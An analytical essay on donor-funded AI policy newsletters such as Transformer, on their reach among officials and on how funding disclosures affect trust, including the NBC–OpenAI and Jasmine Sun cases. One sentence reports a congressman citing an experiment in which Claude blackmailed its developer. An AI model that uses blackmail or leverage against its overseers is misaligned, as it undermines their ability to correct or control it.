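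The missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Penta or Avoq could show its panel a list of ten AI newsletters and ask which ones they had read in the past week. An invented title on the list would catch people who tick everything. If 5% of Penta's 2,060 respondents chose Transformer, the margin of error would be about one percentage point; with 400 respondents, it would be about two. Reporting people with government jobs separately from lobbyists and consultants would also help, because "insiders" includes all three.

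### Competition for an adviser's time

Some newsletters are written only for Transformer's main target readers. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures keep up with technology, sends one to congressional staff every month. The first issue under the newsletter's new name, POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, took eight minutes to read and promised "no vendor bias, no asks, no politics". Its editor, Aubrey Wilson, used to work in Congress.

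Wilson's article on Claude Mythos was more practical than Ford's in Transformer. She told staff that Congress was one of the most heavily attacked targets in the world and that, as far as her organisation knew, it was not part of Project Glasswing. In the same issue, she suggested that offices agree on a code word in case somebody cloned a senator's voice, which a legislative aide could arrange the same day. Transformer has much more politics and argument, which matter more to someone drafting a bill.

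Friedland's policy.ai was written for much the same readers, and large media companies are interested in them too. In February 2026, Washington Post Intelligence hired Benjamin Guggenheim from Politico to write about AI and technology policy (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter*). He had won an award for his reporting on Congress, so he presumably started with more contacts there than most writers at small newsletters.

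This competition weakens the claim that free access gives donor-funded publications a large advantage. Keeping Pace is also free, as is much of what reader-funded writers produce, including everything in Mowshowitz's newsletter. Platformer gives free subscribers one column a week and reserves an extra one, a reporter's notebook, for paying subscribers. Paying subscribers to Clark's Import AI get early access to special essays, some of which he later opens to everyone.

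Publishers can apparently charge for their work and still reach government offices. Politico and Punchbowl both sell subscriptions to professionals, and their morning emails were the leading newsletters in Avoq's 2024 survey. Those emails are free, and the companies use them to attract a large audience, then charge a smaller group for more detail.

Free access probably helps policymakers most when they have no budget for trade news, as may be true of a junior aide, a state legislator's only policy adviser or an official in a small country. A free archive lets them read everything Transformer has published about a bill. The price hardly matters to a senior official in Washington, whose office can buy what it needs.

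Donor funding has a bigger effect on whom the publisher tries to reach. Transformer can pay a reporter to cover Washington because its funders value officials as readers, even if those officials never pay for it. Lee needs readers who will pay or whom advertisers want to reach. Politico can pursue officials and still make money because lobbyists will pay to know what officials know. Few reader-funded newsletters about AI are big enough to do that yet.

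### Looking for traces in public records

An official who relies on a newsletter might cite it in a hearing, a report or the notes to a bill. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these citations. Counting them would be tedious, partly because some titles are ordinary words. A search of congressional records for "Transformer" would also return mentions of electrical equipment and the design behind most language models, and a search for "Asterisk" would return even more false matches. Searching for web addresses and writers' names would work better.

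At a June 2025 hearing, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party were suddenly asking detailed questions about very powerful AI, but none of those Hashim quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* mentioned a newsletter. Jill Tokuda and Dusty Johnson both referred to what one of the witnesses had told them, and Neal Dunn mentioned an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, blackmailed its developer.

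This isn't strong evidence that newsletters played no part. Hashim chose the quotations to show how worried the members were, and politicians rarely explain where an idea came from. One of Dunn's aides could have learned of the blackmail experiment from Transformer, the New York Times or Anthropic itself. Whichever it was, the aide would naturally have cited the experiment, since it sounds more authoritative than an article about it. Citations will therefore tend to undercount the influence of newsletters that mainly summarise other people's work. They should reflect the influence of original reporting more accurately, since it has no earlier source to cite.

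There is better evidence that politicians think Transformer is worth talking to. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that Representative Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, answered the newsletter's questions on a call announcing his plan for AI and the economy. Bores and Trahan have written for it. Politicians might do these things to reach other readers, such as donors and campaigners who care about AI, without reading the newsletter regularly. But their staff must at least know what it is, and they evidently consider its audience useful.

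Officials may also want to keep their reading private. Transformer's issue of 18 September 2026, which criticised Trump, showed seven likes on its web page. That count is almost useless for estimating how many people read the issue, because a civil servant would be unwise to like it publicly.

### From reading to deciding

Even a complete list of officials who read a newsletter wouldn't show whether it changed anything they did. For an article to affect policy, an official has to find it relevant, remember it at the right moment and persuade colleagues who have heard from lobbyists, voters and party leaders. An article may also help an official defend a decision already made, which may help a weak or good policy survive without changing anyone's mind.

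New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, but the governor hadn't yet signed it when Transformer covered it in autumn 2025. Transformer ran Bores's essay defending the bill and an article by Marty Swant and Hashim on the industry's campaign to kill it. The governor signed it that December. Somebody raising money for Transformer could use this sequence to imply to donors that its coverage influenced the governor, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

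The order of events doesn't establish much. Bores had sponsored the bill long before he wrote the article, and both sides were lobbying the governor directly. She would probably have heard his arguments even if Transformer hadn't existed. Stronger evidence would be one of her advisers saying that the article had answered an objection, or a late change to the bill's text that matched a suggestion made nowhere else. Editors who want to know their publication's influence could keep a record of such cases, along with the articles that seemed important but led to nothing.

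A newsletter's influence is even harder to judge when its writer deals with governments directly. According to his employer, Uuk helped shape the EU law's rules for general-purpose AI, and he sits on an advisory board to the Estonian government. Clark co-founded a company that officials have many other reasons to talk to. An official who adopts an idea from one of their newsletters may have already heard it in a meeting. Transformer's influence is easier to isolate in principle because its reporters don't lobby.

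An experiment could properly test whether Transformer informs congressional staff. Transformer could pick half of the offices in Congress at random, personally invite their technology staff to subscribe, and leave the other half alone for six months. An independent pollster could then ask staff in every office a few factual questions about AI bills, without mentioning the newsletter. If staff in the invited offices did better, Transformer would have good evidence that it had informed them.

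The difference would probably be small, because some invited staff would ignore the email and some in the other group already subscribe or would find the newsletter themselves. Knowledge is also easier to change than votes. Congress passes few laws about AI in any six months, and a member may understand a bill and still oppose it because their party does.

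## What readers make of the funding

An official who learns that a newsletter is funded by grants still has to decide whether to believe it. To do that, the official has to judge separately whether the facts are right, whether the writer was free to reach another conclusion, and whether the writer understands the subject. Accuracy is a property of the article, but perceived independence and expertise are readers' opinions, which can be wrong.

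The same funding can improve readers' view of a writer in one respect and worsen it in another. Tarbell's training should make its fellows seem more accurate and expert to readers, but the grants that pay for it give any company the fellows criticise a reason to question their independence. Clark's position at Anthropic presumably makes him seem more expert and less independent.

### What a disclosure should do

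A publication that names its donors may look honest, or it may alert readers to a motive they hadn't considered. Lower trust isn't always a bad result, because readers ought to believe the writing somewhat less if the donors do affect it.

Suppose a reader thinks a new AI model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a newsletter then calls it dangerous. If the writer gets such questions right 80% of the time, the reader should raise the chance to 80%. The reader then learns that the newsletter's donors fear AI, and guesses that a writer those donors chose would call 95% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 60% of safe ones. On that guess, the article still raises the chance from 50%, but only to 61%.

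A reassuring article, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the writer with worried donors. If that writer calls the model safe, the chance of danger falls to 11%, compared with 20% if the first writer does. A reader who knows about Transformer's donors therefore has good reason to take notice when it plays down a danger.

Few readers will do this arithmetic. Some will ignore the disclosure and stay at 80%, and others will dismiss the article and go back to 50%.

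### Experiments on disclosure

The best evidence on expert readers comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. They randomly varied each trial's quality and stated funder, which was a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or none. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high for a company-funded trial as for a government-funded one (odds ratio 0.52). If 50% of doctors would have prescribed the drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would have done so after a company-funded one.

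The doctors marked down company-funded trials at every level of quality, but quality mattered more than the funder. On the same scale, improving a trial from medium to high quality would raise the share of doctors willing to prescribe from 50% to about 75%.

Evidence on how doctors judge trials funded by drug companies applies fairly well to officials and researchers, who also read outside work for their jobs. It applies less well to Coefficient Giving as a funder, because a drug company profits when doctors believe its trial, whereas Coefficient has nothing to sell to frightened readers. People who share Coefficient's concerns may treat it like a public research agency, while people at AI companies may treat it like a lobby. An experiment could find almost no average effect because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

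Readers can also discount too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had about 150 students play a game in which one student guessed the value of coins in a jar, with advice from another who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the guessers were told this, the advisers exaggerated more, and their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers allowed for some of this, but their guesses still rose from about $17 to about $18, so the disclosure left them further from the truth.

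The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and an editor who tells readers that a newsletter is opinionated could feel something similar. But the advisers were students with no reputation to protect, while a writer who exaggerates every week has readers who know the subject and will eventually notice.

Many readers never notice a disclosure. For *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019) showed 738 American adults an advertisement laid out like a news article and labelled as sponsored. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising, and those who did tended to think worse of the publisher. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) found that labels worked better when they used plain words such as "advertising" and when they appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the article rather than at the top.

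The loss of trust doesn't apply directly to Transformer, because advertisers write their own copy and Transformer's donors don't write its articles. Readers probably also fail to notice donor funding, since a donor's name on an ethics page is harder to find than a label on the article, although specialists who read a newsletter every week have more chances to come across it.

Openness may also bring little benefit. In *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet*, Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2014) showed news articles to 1,320 people in Sweden. Signs of openness, such as links to sources and notes about corrections, made almost no difference to how credible people found the articles. The experiment didn't test naming donors, which tells readers about a motive as well as a working method.

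*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) is the most relevant experiment on think tanks. Doberstein gave policy analysts in British Columbia's government summaries of research and randomly changed the stated author. The analysts, who are close to the readers Transformer wants, found the same work more credible when it was attributed to academics than to a think tank or an advocacy group. The result suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's positions at Princeton may help them with officials more than any independence policy could, and that the Center for AI Safety's newsletter starts at a disadvantage. However, Doberstein varied only the author's employer, so the experiment did not test the effect of the donor.

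Direct tests of donor disclosure in nonprofit newsrooms are hard to find, as are experiments on trust in independent newsletters. A pollster could cheaply test disclosure by showing policymakers the same article about AI with one of three notes, naming Coefficient, paying readers or nobody as the funder, and asking separately about accuracy, independence and expertise. Detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take about 400 people in each group. Penta's 2026 survey of policymakers, with more than 2,000 respondents, would have been large enough.

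### NBC News and OpenAI

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, and according to Semafor its complaint was "not with the reporting, but with who paid for it". The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell had taken money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a note to the article about the connection, without drawing attention to the change.

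OpenAI seems not to have challenged any of the facts, and it declined to comment when Semafor asked about the complaint. Crosson, who runs Tarbell, called it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". An executive at an outlet that had benefited from Tarbell's fellowship thought OpenAI should have been examining itself rather than looking for a conspiracy, though the executive was hardly neutral given that benefit.

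OpenAI was right about the disclosure, and NBC evidently came to agree. Someone reading about threats to the Future of Life Institute would want to know that the institute had helped fund the programme paying the reporter. Readers have reason to ask why the reporter chose this story and whether it was too kind to the institute, but the connection is very little reason to doubt that OpenAI made the threats, since the nonprofits that received them could confirm it.

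The size of the donation matters too. The institute's $150,000 was about 0.6% of the money recorded in the Tarbell Center's entry on Trace by late 2026, though the share was probably larger when NBC ran the story. A note that named only the institute would tell readers about the donor with the most obvious conflict but not about Coefficient, the donor Tarbell depends on.

Max Tani, who broke the story for Semafor, thought OpenAI deserved strong scrutiny, but he advised editors to think twice about such fellowships, partly because trust in the media was at a record low. He compared the fellowships to other compromises that struggling publishers make, such as taking a commission when readers buy products the publisher recommends. The comparison is a little unfair to Tarbell, because a publisher earns that commission only if readers buy, while a fellow gets the same pay whatever the article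 concludes.

The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred other newsrooms. Ten months after Semafor's report, NPR was among the first to take money from Tarbell's new fund, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This is evidence of how editors, who need the money, view the funding, but not of how readers view it.

NBC could at least correct a web page, but a newsletter can't change an email that is already in thousands of inboxes. Transformer promises to repeat significant corrections in a later edition, and newsletters should treat late disclosures the same way.

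### Jasmine Sun and The New York Times

Jasmine Sun writes a newsletter about AI and the culture of Silicon Valley. In January 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) named her one of nine reporters in residence, who would spend six months on independent reporting with "full editorial control". Her subject was the communities, values and subcultures behind the AI industry. Omidyar Network had bought shares in Anthropic two years earlier. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* advertised $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in total.

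The fullest account of the dispute is *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a report by the combative American site ZeroHedge. By this account, the Times announced on 17 November that it had hired Sun as an opinion writer with a weekly AI newsletter. The next day, Anthropic priced its shares for its stock-market debut, and the Times published Sun's essay about what the company's employees believed. In the essay, Sun asked whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission as a public company. Sun didn't mention Omidyar Network.

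Some of the claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Omidyar Network supported Sun in 2026 | Omidyar Network, and Sun on her own website |
| The support came to $50,000 | The advertised terms match, but there is no public record of the payment |
| Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares in 2024 | Omidyar Network |
| Its shares were worth over $55 million when trading opened | Only ZeroHedge's report, as summarised by 凤凰网 |
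| Tarbell also funded some of Sun's work | Tarbell's director, in his reply |
| The Times essay did not disclose the funding | The critics, with no published reply from the Times |
| A funder influenced the essay | Nobody; 凤凰网 found no direct evidence |

Crosson replied that Tarbell hadn't funded the Times essay. It had paid for an article about data centres in August, which disclosed the grant. Omidyar Network said its residents had complete editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times. None of the criticism that 凤凰网 describes disputes a fact in Sun's essay.

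*NYTimes*, a post by Strom (2026) on the conservative site HotAir, went further and put "Anthropic funding" in the headline. This is misleading because Sun's money came from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, not from Anthropic itself. Omidyar Network had bought its shares from FTX, so Anthropic didn't receive the purchase price either.

The financial motive also looks weak. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, put Anthropic's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion. If a friendly essay had raised the share price by 0.1%, Omidyar Network would have gained about $55,000 on ZeroHedge's figure, roughly what the residency cost. But the essay would have had to add $1.5 billion to the company's value, which seems unlikely for an opinion piece.

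A better argument for disclosure is that Omidyar Network probably paid for some of the time Sun spent on the essay, which was on much the same subject it had chosen her to cover. Her headline referred to a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees, and the six-month residency fell within that year.

Omidyar Network's reputation was also at stake. According to ImpactAlpha, its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, called the head of the Ford Foundation and nearly a dozen other foundation leaders to interest them in buying Anthropic shares. Omidyar Network then publicly praised the company for its "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety". An essay about whether Anthropic will keep its promises therefore also reflects on Omidyar Network's judgment.

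One sentence in the essay would have been enough to disclose the funding. Omidyar Network (2025) says it encourages "proactive disclosure" by the journalists and outlets it supports, and Sun thanked it by name on a June 2026 version of her newsletter's website. Her newsletter's readers could find the connection more easily than readers of the Times. It isn't clear whether Sun or an editor decided to leave it out of the essay, or whether anyone thought about it. ImpactAlpha did disclose its funding in its article about the share purchase. Where it named the two foundations, it added in brackets that both had sponsored its work and that Ford had invested in it.

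The Times had made a similar mistake before. It had promised that its columnist Nicholas Kristof would disclose when he wrote about people who had donated to his campaign for governor of Oregon. Tani (2026) reported in *New York Times’ Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* that he had quoted such donors. A large newspaper with paying readers and formal rules can evidently miss a conflict of interest as easily as a small newsletter can.

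Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists Brian Merchant, a critic of Anthropic who writes Blood in the Machine, among its past residents. Merchant had written an article accusing the company of "AI ethics slop", and when it filed to go public, he discussed on public radio how it had marketed itself as the "ethical" one (WNYC, *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*). One hostile former resident doesn't show that every resident feels equally free to criticise Anthropic, but his example counts against the idea that the programme buys praise.

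### The same test for reader-funded writers

Merchant and Sun both charge readers, and both have received money from Omidyar Network. Sun charges $10 a month or $70 a year and tells readers that paid subscribers are "what keeps this going". After fees, she would need about 820 annual subscribers to match a $50,000 residency. She also lists Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, but doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell how much of her income comes from subscriptions. She discloses that she worked at Substack until 2025, which readers would want to know if she wrote about newsletter platforms.

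Subscriptions can hide a conflict of interest too. If a newsletter had 550 paying readers at $100 a year, and an AI company bought 100 of those subscriptions for its staff, the company would supply 18% of the income, and no usual standard would require the writer to mention it. A grant of the same $10,000 from the same company would look like a scandal. Lee's survey suggests that such a purchase is plausible, since many of the respondents worked on AI.

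Consulting can matter more than subscriptions because one client may pay as much as hundreds of readers. A reader of Mowshowitz's weekly posts would reasonably want to know whether any of his clients is an AI company or an investor in one. Readers would also reasonably want to know about speaking fees and any shares a writer kept from an old job.

Clark probably has the largest financial interest in the field, and it is public. Pollard reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That implies they hold $140 billion in total, an average of $20 billion each, and would keep an average of about $4 billion each after the donations. Readers of Import AI know that Clark co-founded Anthropic, but probably few who signed up years ago imagined a sum that large.

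The stock-market debut also makes family ties matter more. Many Anthropic employees own shares and can't sell or give away most of them until next spring, so for now they have a strong interest in the price. A writer who discloses that their partner works there could usefully add whether the partner owns shares.

These private interests seem to have caused far less public argument than the grants to NBC's reporter and to Sun. This may be because writers without donors have fewer conflicts, or because their conflicts are harder to find. Tarbell lists its funders and Omidyar Network publishes the names of its residents, so OpenAI and ZeroHedge could base their complaints on public information, which nobody can do with a private list of consulting clients.

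### Which money is easier to judge?

Critics of donor funding can make a strong case that donors can affect which stories and experts readers come across, even if they don't change any facts. An accurate article may still be one that only a worried donor would have paid for. Donor funding also gives companies an easy way to avoid answering criticism. When NBC reported OpenAI's threats, the company complained about a $150,000 donor, and part of the discussion moved from OpenAI's conduct to the reporter's pay. The experiment with doctors suggests that expert readers rate even the best work lower when they distrust the funder.

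The defence of donor funding is that readers can allow for a bias they know about. Coefficient publishes its grants and its reasons for worrying about AI, so readers can guess which way a Transformer article is likely to lean, and believe it a bit less when it does and a bit more when it leans the other way. They can't do that for a consulting client or a block of company subscriptions. Having paying subscribers doesn't remove such interests either. Sun had them and Merchant has them, and readers wouldn't have learned about Omidyar Network from either label.

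The defence is convincing for a single article whose readers know who paid for it, but much less so when the donor's name appears only on a separate page, because the advertising experiments suggest that most people won't see it. The defence also doesn't apply to stories that no publication had the money or inclination to cover.

Donor-funded and reader-funded writers could follow the same rule. In each article, they would name anyone with an interest in its subject who had supplied more than, say, 5% of their income in the past two years. They would also disclose any shares they or their partners owned in a company they discussed. NBC's reporter would have named Tarbell and its link to the institute. Sun would almost certainly have named Omidyar Network. A newsletter that sold a fifth of its subscriptions to an AI company would have to name the company, which it doesn't have to do now.
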